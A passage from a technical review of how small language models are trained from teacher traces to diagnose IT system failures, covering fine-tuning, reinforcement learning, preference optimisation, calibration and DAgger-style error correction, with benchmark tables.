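He and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University and Alibaba Cloud built OpsLLM in three sizes from Qwen2.5 models. Preparing the data took about three months. They started with 65,753 samples, and two experts labelled 1,000 of the question-and-answer pairs as good or bad. A large model then applied written rules to the same pairs, and the team revised the rules until the model agreed confidently with the experts at least 95% of the time. The model then used those rules to filter the rest, leaving the 15,027 examples.

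After supervised fine-tuning, the team ran reinforcement learning on 1,538 other failures they had caused in the same shop, Online Boutique. They rewarded the model first for naming the right component, and later for also naming the right type of fault.

The diagnosis test used three sets of incidents: 62 from the fine-tuning data, 300 new ones from the same shop, and 365 from the AIOps 2025 Challenge, a public competition that uses a different system. The prompt listed the possible components and fault types, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched both labels exactly. The figures are percentages.

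| Model | Seen in training | New, same shop | External competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untuned | 8.1 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| OpsLLM-7B | 38.7 | 41.3 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, untuned | 9.7 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| OpsLLM-14B | 53.2 | 56.0 | 21.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, untuned | 11.3 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| OpsLLM-32B | 77.4 | 79.0 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.2, untuned | 22.6 | 10.3 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, untuned | 22.6 | 11.7 | 27.4 |

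The trained models did about as well on new incidents from the shop as on those they had seen, so they had not simply memorised the training examples. But the new incidents involved the same 11 services, the same program for condensing telemetry, and the same few kinds of fault, such as overloaded processors and lost network packets. The reinforcement learning stage had also added many more examples of the same sort. On the external competition, the 32B model's score fell from 79% to 32%, which is still five times the untuned model's score but only five points above that of an untuned 80B reasoning model. On 50 incidents from TrainTicket, another unseen system, the 14B model gained 10 points.

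GPT-5.2 solved only 10% of the shop's incidents, which is odd given how few kinds of fault there were. An answer also had to give the right level, meaning whether the fault lay in one Pod, a whole service or a machine. In an earlier trial on 150 incidents, He and colleagues found that even when three larger models identified the right component, they got the level wrong 66–100% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign of unreliable reasoning. It could also mean that the models didn't know where the test drew the line between a faulty Pod and a faulty service, which a few hundred training examples would make clear. If so, part of OpsLLM-32B's 70-point gain comes from learning how the test labels faults.

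Training on text about operations did much less. The 14,431 examples from manuals and websites raised OpsLLM-32B's score on an external set of knowledge questions from 76.8% to 88.7%, but raised the 7B model's score only from 66.1% to 66.3%. He and colleagues also tested four operations models from other developers, which solved between 0% and 17% of the shop's new incidents. Lee and colleagues tested OpsAgent, a 14-billion-parameter model with more specialised training that included both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It solved only 18.5% of the incidents from OpenRCA's banking system.

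He and colleagues credit the gain in diagnosis to reinforcement learning and argue that fine-tuning alone helps little. However, the 14B model diagnosed fewer failures when they left the 596 fault examples out of its fine-tuning. Their main comparison is between the untuned model and the finished one, so it doesn't show how much each stage contributed.

### What fine-tuning added by itself

Research on mobile networks separates the two stages most clearly. *Reasoning Language Models for Root Cause Analysis in 5G Wireless Networks* (Sana, Piovesan and colleagues, 2025) introduced TeleLogs, a set of simulated test drives. In each one, a car carries a device through an area covered by several 5G antennas, and the download speed drops below 600 megabits per second. The model receives the measurements and antenna settings and has to pick the cause from a list of eight.

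In one example, the data speed fell to 0.14 megabits per second while the device was connected to one cell (the area that one antenna serves) and recovered soon after it switched to a neighbouring cell. The trained 32B model concluded that the device should have switched earlier. It ruled out the other causes because, for instance, the car was moving too slowly for its speed to matter and the device had changed cells only once.

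To produce the training traces, the team had two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, work through each case. The team sometimes instructed them to eliminate causes one by one, and sometimes to assume each cause in turn and look for a contradiction. Another model then chose an answer by majority vote. If the answer was right, this model rewrote the reasoning in a short fixed format (data analysis, possible causes, conclusion and summary), removing backtracking and repeated checks. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward of 1 for the right cause and 0 for anything else.

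The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over four attempts at each question. For the last column, the team renumbered the causes and changed the order of the tables so a model couldn't rely on their position.

| Qwen2.5 student | Untuned | Fine-tuning only | Reinforcement learning only | Both | Both, shuffled test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 11.3 | 19.6 | 19.8 | 80.4 or 87.6 | 75.9 |
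| 7B | 12.1 | 48.4 | 39.2 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| 32B | 18.9 | 49.5 | 91.3 | 95.9 | 93.2 |

Two of these entries are uncertain. Sana and colleagues give two different results for the finished 1.5B model. They also write that reinforcement learning alone beat fine-tuning alone at 7B, but their figures show the opposite, so those two numbers may be swapped.

With eight causes to choose from, random guessing would score 12.5%. The untuned 1.5B and 7B models therefore did no better than chance. Fine-tuning alone brought the two larger students to about 50% accuracy.

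How much fine-tuning helps depends on whether reinforcement learning follows it. Fine-tuning alone added 31 points to the 32B student. Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning added fewer than five points over reinforcement learning alone, because that student could learn almost everything from its own attempts. For the 1.5B student, by contrast, each method alone added about eight points, but the two together added around 70.

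This is probably because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does. A model that guesses among eight causes earns a reward about once in eight attempts, and it learns nothing about diagnosis from a lucky guess. Fine-tuning on traces gives it some sensible attempts to build on. Sana and colleagues similarly argue that fine-tuning first narrows the model's output to reasonable responses. Other methods, such as *AOI* (2026) for cloud diagnosis, get extra training signal from failed investigations.

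The scores are high partly because the task is well defined. Each case has one cause from a known list, and the prompt states several causes as simple limits, such as a speed above 40 kilometres per hour or a distance of more than one kilometre. A short program could check some of these without a language model. Shuffling lowered the 32B student's score by only about three points but lowered the smaller students' scores by roughly 5 to 12, so the smaller students had learned more of the test's layout. There is some outside support for tuning on this kind of task. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, reports that a version of Google's open-weight Gemma fine-tuned by the telecom company AT&T scored highest on TeleLogs in the second edition of GSMA's benchmarks, although large general models still led overall.

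### Traces in the prompt

A team can test how useful its traces are by putting them in the prompt before it pays for training. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues with three stored GPT-5 investigations, evidence closure rose more than accuracy. The table shows evidence closure alongside the accuracy figures given earlier. All figures are percentages averaged across Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

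| Help in the prompt | Accuracy, Online Boutique | Evidence closure, Online Boutique | Accuracy, TrainTicket | Evidence closure, TrainTicket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 62 | 58 | 40 |
| Three retrieved traces | 79 | 75 | 56 | 46 |
| Written procedures | 71 | 64 | 60 | 42 |

With retrieved traces, the three models reached closure on 75% of Online Boutique incidents, nearly twice GPT-5's rate of 39% in the main experiment. Three successful examples together may show more of the necessary checks than any one alone.

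Results on TrainTicket differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Retrieved traces raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 53% to 58% and its closure from 30% to 48%, but cut DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 63% to 55%. Written procedures gave Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly higher accuracy (61%) but lower closure (39%) than traces did. A team would have to test its own model on its own system.

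The experiment also made retrieval easier than it would be in practice. Wang and colleagues split the incidents of each root cause roughly in half between the store and the test. Neither method used the true cause to choose its examples, but the store usually had a case with the same cause as the test incident, provided that GPT-5 had solved one. A new kind of failure would have no such match. Edge Delta's split has the same weakness, so both results are best read as gains on recurring failures.

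A worked example may also help by giving the model an answer to copy, without improving its investigation. When Lee and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a correct diagnosis of another incident, the benefit depended largely on whether that incident had the same faulty component.

None of these studies compares retrieving traces with fine-tuning on them, using copies of the same model on the same incidents. Until one does, a nine-point gain from retrieval is a reasonable minimum for fine-tuning to beat on familiar failures. Retrieval also lets a team add a new trace on the day of an incident and avoid retraining when the system changes. But the model has to process three extra investigations with every incident, which adds to the cost and takes up space in a small model's context window. The models in the experiment were also fairly strong already. Wang and colleagues didn't try retrieval on Qwen3-8B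 or Qwen3-14B, which have more to gain but may be worse at using long examples.

### Agents outside operations

Research on question answering offers a cleaner test of agent traces, with several student sizes and no reinforcement learning. In *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025) had a teacher model, Qwen2.5-32B, answer 1,000 factual and 2,000 mathematical questions. At each step, the teacher wrote some reasoning and a short program that could do arithmetic or search a copy of Wikipedia. The team kept the traces with correct answers, masked the tool outputs and trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models with LoRA. They then tested these students on eight question sets, six of them from collections not used in training.

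| Model | Untuned, without tools | Untuned, with tools | Trained on traces, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.0 | 1.8 | 19.2 |
| 1.5B | 20.3 | 7.9 | 28.0 |
| 3B | 29.2 | 21.2 | 33.6 |
| 7B | 33.2 | 36.5 | 39.9 |
| 32B teacher | 39.5 | 46.0 | – |

The size of the gain depends on the baseline. Compared with the untuned model using tools, training added 20 points at 1.5B but only three at 7B. Before training, the three smallest models did worse with tools than without them because they often wrote programs that wouldn't run, so much of their improvement came from learning to use the tools at all. Compared with its better untuned score, with or without tools, each model gained between three and eight points.

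A similar effect is likely in diagnosis. Untuned Qwen3-8B repeated 45% of its calls on Online Boutique, and a student that only stopped repeating calls would have more steps left for useful checks. Its score might rise a good deal before it learned anything about reading the evidence. Reporting the share of repeated or invalid calls before and after training, alongside accuracy and closure, would help separate this gain from better reading of the evidence.

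The traces also improved the students' tool use, but unevenly. Larger students searched more often, while smaller ones tended to rely on the first document they found even when it lacked the answer, much like a diagnostic agent that settles on the first anomaly. Kang and colleagues raised the averages by another two to three points with two additions. They started the teacher's traces with a more careful first thought, and they had the student draft eight versions of each step, discard those that failed to run and choose the most common result. A diagnostic agent could draft several read-only queries in the same way, though this would put extra load on the system under investigation.

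At 7B, the student trained on plain traces remained about six points behind its teacher. Lyu, Wang and colleagues later repeated this kind of imitation with a stronger 72B teacher and a different mix of tests (*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, 2026). Their 7B student averaged 43.0 and the teacher 51.1.

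## What imitation keeps and what it loses

A student model can learn its teacher's style without learning its abilities. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) argued this about early attempts to copy ChatGPT. They fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers, who didn't know which model had written which answer, rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. On tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the students did no better than the original models, and sometimes did worse.

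The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned model also did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained student 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One student explained a machine learning method in the same format as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and a summary, but the content was completely wrong. GPT-4 overrated the students' answers as the crowd workers did, so a language model used to judge a student's diagnoses may overrate them too.

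Imitation worked better when the training data was narrow. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of one test. Training on them raised a 13B model's score on that test from 20% to 27%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Training on the general conversations instead lowered the 13B model's score to 15%. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has, and that training it to state facts it doesn't know may teach it to guess.

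Diagnostic traces avoid some of these problems. They cover a narrow task and show the steps as well as the answer. The facts of an incident come from tools, so the student doesn't have to know them beforehand. The students that Kang and colleagues trained on traces with a search tool improved at every size, mostly on question sets from outside the training collections. Later work weakened the claim that imitation teaches only style, but it did not show that students learn everything a trace demonstrates. Some parts of an investigation seem much easier to copy than others.

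### Format, tools and checks

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) found in *ThinkFL* that simple fine-tuning on examples of tool calls was enough to teach small models to call diagnostic tools in the correct format. But when they ran Llama 3.2 3B inside two existing diagnostic agents, the agents ranked the true cause first in only 11% and 3% of cases. The models changed their goal from one turn to the next, or copied the wrong service name from a long output into the next tool call.

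A student also learns which tools to use. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a 32B coding model trained on its traces, and found that the student used the teacher's full range of actions but relied more heavily on a few of them. The student's successful runs shared only slightly more of the teacher's tool-call patterns than its failed runs did (20.4% versus 19.3%), which is at most weak evidence that copying the teacher's procedure helps.

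The best evidence on the checks themselves comes from medicine. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), Qwen3-4B had to question simulated patients, use the right tools and reach a diagnosis. The table shows its results on 50 new cases before and after fine-tuning on successful traces.

| Measure | Untuned | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Essential questions asked | 39.7% | 77.5% |
| Required tools used | 3% | 33% |
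| Correct diagnosis | 26% | 39% |
| Passed the strict standard | 0% | 8% |

The student model learned to choose the right questions faster than it learned to interpret the answers. The two measures start from different levels, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, but we would expect this pattern if a checklist is easier to learn from traces than judgment is.

It is less clear whether a student learns to make its checks in a sensible order, because none of these studies measured this on system failures. The order score in Cloud-OpsBench would be a suitable test.

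The reasoning between the steps may be hard for a very small student to use. In *Learning to Act with Task Progress*, Gan (2026) trained a 1.7B student on 404 demonstrations in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The student completed 72.4% of unseen tasks when trained only on the actions, but 48.3% when trained on the teacher's reasoning. With 200 demonstrations, labeling each action with a short name for the current stage of the task raised success from 48.0% to 67.7%. In contrast, Caccia and colleagues' larger web agent did best with reasoning in every trace. Gan's result may not hold for diagnosis, because ALFWorld tasks follow regular patterns and the harness let the student choose only among permitted actions. Still, a label such as "checking the selector" would be easy to try with a student that can't make use of long explanations.

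### A sound analysis and a wrong answer

Weighing the evidence appears to be the harder part. Lee and colleagues studied it in an untuned small model, Qwen3-4B, using the Bank data set from OpenRCA, which covers ten days and 136 deliberately caused failures in a banking system. For each of 80 incidents, they gave the model a list of the components with unusual signals and the connections between them, and collected eight responses, 640 in all. Claude Opus 5 labelled the reasoning in each response twice, a third judgment settled disagreements, and the researchers reviewed the final labels.

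In all 640 traces, the model examined at least two candidates and considered how a fault might spread between them. Yet Lee and colleagues found three recurring problems in how it chose its answer:

- In 76% of the traces, it justified its choice by a large anomaly score, a number that shows how unusual a reading is.
- In 68%, its answer departed from its own analysis of how the fault had spread.
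- In 66%, it credited the chosen component with a signal that belonged to another one.

In one incident, the fault was in a component called IG02. The model identified disk problems there, determined that the Tomcat servers, which run the bank's Java programs, were downstream of IG02, and inferred that the trouble had probably started upstream. But it then named Tomcat01 as the cause, because that server had high memory use and many log entries about garbage collection, the routine process by which a Java program frees memory.

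In this case, the model's own analysis pointed to the Apache servers, which weren't the cause either, so following it would still have led to a wrong answer. The 68% therefore measures inconsistency, and being consistent would have corrected only some of those answers.

Part of the trouble lay in the prompt. The usual anomaly score for a metric is

z = |v − μ| / σ

Here v is the most unusual value during the incident, μ is the average value and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the value normally varies. Existing systems estimate μ and σ from the few minutes around the incident and flag any signal with z above 3. On Tomcat01, garbage collection made one memory reading rise and fall every five minutes. A few minutes of data didn't cover the full swing, so the estimate of σ was too small, and the system flagged this reading in 97% of the ten-minute windows when nothing was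 wrong. The prompt presented this reading in the same way as one for cache memory, even though the system flagged the cache reading in only 17 windows in ten days, 13 of them during incidents.

As a result, the true cause was among the candidates in 99% of incidents but scored highest in only 8%. An engineer who knew the system would discount the memory reading, but a trace containing only their queries and conclusion wouldn't show why.

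### Copying the answer from an example

Lee and colleagues then tested whether the model would choose better after seeing a good diagnosis. The prompt now included one example of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, reasoning step by step to the correct cause of a different incident.

| Example in the prompt | Correct answers | Answers that named the example's cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | – |
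| Same faulty component, names shown | 56% | 56% |
| Same faulty component, names masked | 21% | – |
| Different faulty component, names shown | 9% | 44% |

Most of the jump from 16% to 56% depended on the component names in the example. With the names hidden, the same reasoning raised the model's score by only five points. When the example had a different cause, the model did worse than with no example, because it often repeated the example's answer. Treating copies of the same server as one, 67% of its answers matched the example's cause.

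This imitation took place within a prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning on many incidents with varied causes should make such copying less useful, but a training set in which one component is usually at fault would encourage it.

Lee and colleagues found another shortcut in FoundRoot-14B, which learned a structured diagnostic procedure through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. On the inputs its developers released, the model's first choice was the component with the most anomalous metrics 72% of the time. That choice was right in 83% of the incidents where that component was the cause, and in none of the others.

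A one-line program that always named the component with the most anomalous metrics would have beaten FoundRoot on those inputs. It would have been right in every incident of the first kind and wrong in all the others, which FoundRoot also got wrong. A model can therefore be trained on a diagnostic procedure and still choose the component with the most anomalous metrics. Imitation didn't necessarily create this shortcut, since the reinforcement learning could have encouraged it, or the original model could have had it already.

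### Training only the decision

Because the small model already wrote out a reasonable analysis, Lee and colleagues trained only what came after it. They built their training examples from the model's own responses:

1. The untuned model answers each training incident 32 times, or eight times in the largest data set.
2. The team cuts the reasoning at 30%, 45% and 60% of its length. A reviewing model, Claude Opus 5, discards any beginning that has already settled on an answer, repeats itself or includes something absent from the prompt.
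3. The small model continues each remaining beginning 16 times.
4. If some continuations reach the right answer and others don't, the team pairs a right one with a wrong one.

The two continuations in such a pair share an analysis but differ in their conclusions. In one example, both used the same log entry, which recorded that the cart service had stopped. One identified the front end as the cause because of its high anomaly score, while the other identified the cart service as the cause and the front end's timeouts as an effect.

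When all 16 continuations were wrong, the team gave the model a hint about where or when to look and, if that failed, the answer itself. They kept correct continuations and removed the hint before training. They also paired partly right answers with answers that got fewer parts right. Claude Opus 5 checked every preferred continuation twice, and the team dropped any pair in which it found a claim the prompt didn't support.

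The team then used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses to the same input. Their version, called direct preference optimisation, reduces this loss for each pair:

L = − log σ( β · [ log( πθ(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − log( πθ(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ) ] )

- x is the prompt plus the shared beginning.
- y₊ is the preferred continuation and y₋ the rejected one.
- πθ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to a continuation, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gave it.
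- σ here is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1 (it isn't the standard deviation).
- β, set to 0.1, controls how far the model moves from its original behaviour.

At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred continuation ten times as likely as before and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.49. The shared beginning is only context, so the model isn't trained to reproduce the analysis.

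The effect is easiest to see in a failure of a machine in a Kubernetes cluster. Given the same prompt, the untuned and trained models both reported that the machine's memory had become abnormal at 18:11, that the front end had logged two errors, and that the front end was responding slightly faster than normal, in 0.8 times its usual time. The untuned model diagnosed a network attack on the front end because the errors were there. The trained model ruled out the front end because it wasn't slow, and chose the machine as the cause. Across eight responses each, the untuned model mentioned the machine in seven but chose it in only one, while the trained model chose it in all eight.

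### The better prompt and the training

Lee and colleagues also improved the prompt. Beside each anomaly score, they printed how often the same signal looks anomalous when nothing is wrong:

r = fault-free windows in which the signal is flagged / all fault-free windows

A component whose unusual signals are rare in normal operation moves to the top of the list. Before any training, the first component on the new list was the true cause in two-thirds of incidents on Bank. The team also estimated μ and σ from the whole fault-free period, which cut false alarms for Tomcat01's memory from 97% of windows to 4%.

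The next table separates the two changes. It shows average outcome accuracy across the three OpenRCA data sets, in per cent.

| Model | Usual prompt, untuned | Better prompt, untuned | Better prompt, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 20 | 33 |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 26 | 34 |

For the 4B model, the better prompt added about 16 points and training added another 13. So more than half of the improvement came from information the model had lacked, which training on the decision could not have supplied. Size still mattered, since models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters reached only 19–20% after training.

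On Bank, the finished 4B system answered 48.7% of incidents completely, compared with 18.5% for the specialised OpsAgent-14B. That gap reflects both changes, because OpsAgent used its own, older kind of input. The system scored 33.0% on Bank with the ordinary right-and-wrong pairs, and 47.1% after the team added pairs built with hints for cases where the model had never found the answer by itself.

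Bank was also the best case. On Market, an online shop where 45% of the test queries involve two faults at once, the method only tied with OpsAgent at 11.9%. It did better on the two-fault queries (9.7% against at most 4.0% for any other method), but OpsAgent did better on single faults (17.6% against 13.6%). These figures come from a random split within each system, so they don't establish how well the training carries over to other systems. Lee and colleagues also built the record of normal behaviour partly from data recorded after the incidents, which a company wouldn't have during an incident.

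None of these experiments trained Qwen3-4B to imitate an expert. The 640 traces came from an untuned model, the worked examples were in a prompt, and the training used the model's own text. Any conclusion about imitation is therefore partly inference. If a small model can already write out the procedure, traces that mainly demonstrate it may do little to improve the decision that follows.

Sana and colleagues' 32B student is some evidence to the contrary, since it learned to make better decisions from fine-tuning alone. But its mobile network cases required less judgment than a list of noisy signals does.

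A team can test its student for this weakness. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes giving a student the first part of a teacher's correct solution and measuring how often the student finishes it correctly. In diagnosis, a student that fails on its own but succeeds when given the teacher's evidence needs practice gathering evidence, while one that still fails with all the evidence has trouble making the right decision from it.

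### Stopping and changing course

Small models are poor at recognising when they have enough evidence. Zhang and colleagues saw them stop before finding the crucial fact, or continue until extra outputs confused them. A trace shows where the expert stopped but often not why, so a student that learns to copy the length of investigations may stop after the usual number of steps regardless of what it has found. Training on GPT-5's short traces could reinforce the tendency to stop too early.

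There seems to be no direct test of whether student models learn when to stop investigating a system failure. Bi and colleagues came close by training a model to judge whether the evidence was strong enough to close an investigation, but they taught this as a separate decision instead of leaving it to imitation. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026), a study of distilled reasoning models, compares how much reasoning a teacher and a student spend on each problem to see whether the same problems are hard for both. Comparing the number of checks a teacher and a student run on each incident in the same way would show whether the student adjusts its effort or just copies an average.

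There is direct evidence that imitation can remove a model's habit of revising its reasoning. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 40,000 chemistry traces from a larger model, Kimi K3, and counted how often each model went back on an earlier step in its written reasoning.

| Source of the traces | Traces with any backtracking | Backtracks per 1,000 tokens |
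|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% | 11.9 |
| Kimi K3's training traces | 10.6% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning | 12.6% | 0.27 |

The student almost exactly matched its training data, and further training on its own output barely changed this (14.6% at the end). The study gives two possible reasons why the teacher's traces contained so little backtracking: the teacher had already seen the correct product of each reaction, and its instructions asked for a short trace with fixed headings. Writers of incident reports also usually know the answer when they write.

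Less backtracking isn't always a loss. Sana and colleagues deliberately removed it from their traces and still got large gains, and an untuned model that backtracks twelve times per thousand tokens is probably wasting some of those tokens. The backtracking that matters most in diagnosis follows new evidence from a tool. The chemistry traces contained no such investigation, so the experiment shows how completely a student model can adopt a teacher's habit, but not how well it responds to an unexpected log line.

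*Grounded or Guessing?* (Riddell, 2026), a thesis that extends the study by Riddell and colleagues, gives an idea of how often models fail to respond to such surprises. It covers six open models with 3 to 104 billion parameters, none tuned for the task. GPT-5, used as a judge, found that agents in a plain loop of reasoning and tool calls settled on one explanation too early in 24% of traces and repeated earlier steps or stalled in 25%. In 5% of traces, they kept a belief that later evidence had contradicted, and this share rose to 13% when they had to write a plan first.

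Traces with any of these failures were at least 15 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer. This is only an association, because hard incidents may cause both the failure and the wrong answer. Another failure, relying on weak evidence, appeared in 70–85% of traces, and those traces had slightly better results. Riddell attributes this to the scoring. The models had to offer three explanations, so a trace could be right on the first and still count as weakly supported because of the other two.

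Riddell's comparison across models gives some reason to think training could help. Failures of procedure, such as stalling, varied a great deal from model to model, but failures of domain knowledge, such as misreading a metric or picking evidence without a system, were about as common in all of them. The models evidently didn't learn how engineers read alerts just by being larger. Riddell suggests that fine-tuning on diagnosis might teach them this, but doesn't test it. Riddell also reports a simpler failure that imitation should be able to fix. Qwen3-4B used its tools in only 23% of its plain-loop investigations, while the other models did so in about 95%.

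### Admitting doubt

A diagnostic agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that diagnoses it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Engineers need this because they have to decide whether to act on an answer or keep looking. According to the review *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), whether calibration passes from a teacher to a smaller agent is "largely untested".

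Copying the teacher may not work as well for the student. The student is less able, so confidence that suits the teacher is too high for the student. The student's own mistakes also lead it into situations that the teacher's traces don't cover.

The problem is worse when the teacher knows something that the student doesn't. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) analyses a type of distillation in which the teacher sees extra information, such as a hint, and the student learns to match the teacher's word-by-word probabilities without it. Let X be what the student sees, Z the teacher's extra information, μ(X) the student's chance of being right, and μT(X, Z) the teacher's. If the extra information helps, then on average

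E[μT(X, Z) | X] ≥ μ(X)

with a strict inequality in at least some cases. Suppose that the symptoms of an incident fit two causes equally well. A student that sees only the symptoms can be right half the time, while a teacher that has read the incident report is right nearly every time and writes accordingly. The student learns the teacher's certainty without the knowledge behind it.

The analysis doesn't directly cover fine-tuning on stored traces, where the student copies text instead of matching probabilities, but the same mismatch exists whenever the writer of a trace already knows the answer. Lee and colleagues used hints in a similar way but discarded any continuation that mentioned the hint and checked the rest against the original prompt. These steps keep out unsupported claims, though a supported claim can still be stated too confidently.

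A student can learn to express doubt if its training data contain the right labels. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compared two sets of labels for teaching Qwen3-14B to state its confidence. One set was the model's own earlier statements. The other came from a probe, a small program that estimates from the model's internal activity whether its answer is right. On the tenth of the questions where the model did worst, it answered 14% correctly but stated an average confidence of 68% before this training. Training on its own statements raised that to 76%, while training on the probe's estimates lowered it to 30%, which is still too high. Traces in which the teacher always sounds sure are likely to have a similar effect to the model's own statements.

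In some cases the model already recognises the problem and answers anyway. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) describes a question that asks for the cost of a 36-minute phone call and gives the rate after the sixteenth minute, but not the initial rate. Reasoning models usually notice the gap within a few sentences, then calculate an answer. Similarly, Qwen3-4B would analyse how a fault spread and then choose by the anomaly score. The remedy here also used the model's own abilities. The researchers used one unanswerable question to train the model to respond like a copy of itself that had been given a two-sentence instruction to abstain. Afterwards, it answered despite its own doubts just over a tenth as often.

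Nobody seems to have tried this on system failures, but a benchmark of stored tool outputs would make a test fairly simple. In the currency Service incident, a team could withhold the Pods' labels and the configuration file, so that the agent sees only a selector and an empty list of endpoints. A missing label would then be one of several possible explanations, and the right response would be to say which check is missing. Scoring a student on each incident with and without the withheld evidence would show whether it had learned to tell the two versions apart or only to imitate how an expert sounds.

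## Learning from errors: corrected traces, teacher feedback and reinforcement learning

Imitation also prepares a student poorly for its own mistakes, because expert traces rarely cover the situations that follow them. If a student has a 5% chance of leaving the expert's path at each step, it stays on the path for 8 steps in 66% of investigations and for 20 steps, the limit in Cloud-OpsBench, in 36%. It may leave the path by querying the wrong service or mistaking a harmless warning for the cause. Not every departure is a mistake, because most incidents have several good routes.

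*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (Gao, Zou and Marttinen, 2026) found that a good agent's traces seldom show recovery from errors. The study sampled points from a teacher's and a student's runs on four kinds of task: answering questions with tools, office work, simulated housework and online shopping. An earlier error was still uncorrected at 14–19% of the points in the teacher's runs and 83–85% of those in the student's. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the paper's figures imply that the teacher's next step noticed and addressed such an error at about 54% of all points in the student's runs, but at only 14% in its own.

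### How errors build up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the worst-case cost of imitation grows with the square of the task's length. Let H be the number of steps and ε the student's chance of departing from the expert's action at each step, measured in situations that the expert reaches. In the worst case, one wrong step spoils every step after it. Lyu and colleagues write the resulting limit on the expected number of extra wrong steps as

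ε · H · (H − 1) / 2

With ε at 0.05, the limit is 1.4 wrong steps in an 8-step investigation and 9.5 in a 20-step one, so making the investigation two and a half times as long raises the limit nearly sevenfold.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

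1. Train the student on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the student act, with the expert taking over some of the steps.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in every situation that came up, including those the student caused.
4. Add these answers to the training set, retrain the student and repeat, with the expert taking over less often each time.

The worst-case number of wrong steps then grows in proportion to the length of the task. Lyu and colleagues' version of the bound, for their own method, is ε · H, or 0.4 wrong steps in a task of 8 steps and 1.0 in a task of 20.

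This bound depends on three conditions. The student's error rate must be low in the situations that the student itself reaches, which is harder to achieve than a low rate in those the expert reaches. The expert must also be able to recover from a single mistake at limited cost. Finally, the proof assumes that, over many rounds of training, the student's average error comes close to that of the best single model chosen in hindsight, and nothing guarantees this for a large neural network. Lyu and colleagues say that their own linear result is conditional and does not guarantee that the problem disappears in practice.

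Diagnosis meets the recovery condition better than many tasks do, because a useless query leaves the system unchanged. The query still uses up a step and adds text that may mislead the agent later, and a wrong repair can do lasting damage.

### Correcting the first mistake

Lyu and colleagues had the teacher correct only the student's earliest error. They first fine-tuned a 7B student on ordinary teacher traces, using a fifth of the training data, so that it could use its tools. The student then attempted new mathematical and factual questions by itself. When its answer was wrong, the teacher, a 72B model, looked for the first wrong step and replaced it, and the student continued from there. The teacher could step in up to five times.

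The team kept a corrected trace only if it ended in the right answer, which served as an indirect check on the teacher's corrections. Most questions needed at most one correction, and each used about 800 teacher tokens for mathematics and 1,300 for searches.

Half of the new traces went into further fine-tuning and the other half into reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the student started each question just before its original mistake instead of from the beginning. A correct final answer received the largest reward. If the answer was wrong, the student could still receive 0.5 for making the teacher's correction by itself, or 0.1 for a well-formed step that avoided the old mistake.

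The table shows average scores on eight tests of mathematics and factual questions.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| 7B student, teacher traces only | 43.0 |
| 7B student, corrected traces | 46.1 |
| 7B student, teacher traces, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 48.2 |
| 7B student, corrected traces, then reinforcement learning from before the mistake | 52.3 |
| 72B teacher | 51.1 |

With the same number of training questions, models trained on corrected traces scored three points higher than models trained on teacher traces, and reinforcement learning added another six. When the team ran reinforcement learning from the start of each question instead of near the mistake, the score was 48.4, so most of this stage's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning came from starting near the mistake. Most of the figures for ordinary reinforcement learning come from another team's paper,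 so that comparison is less exact.

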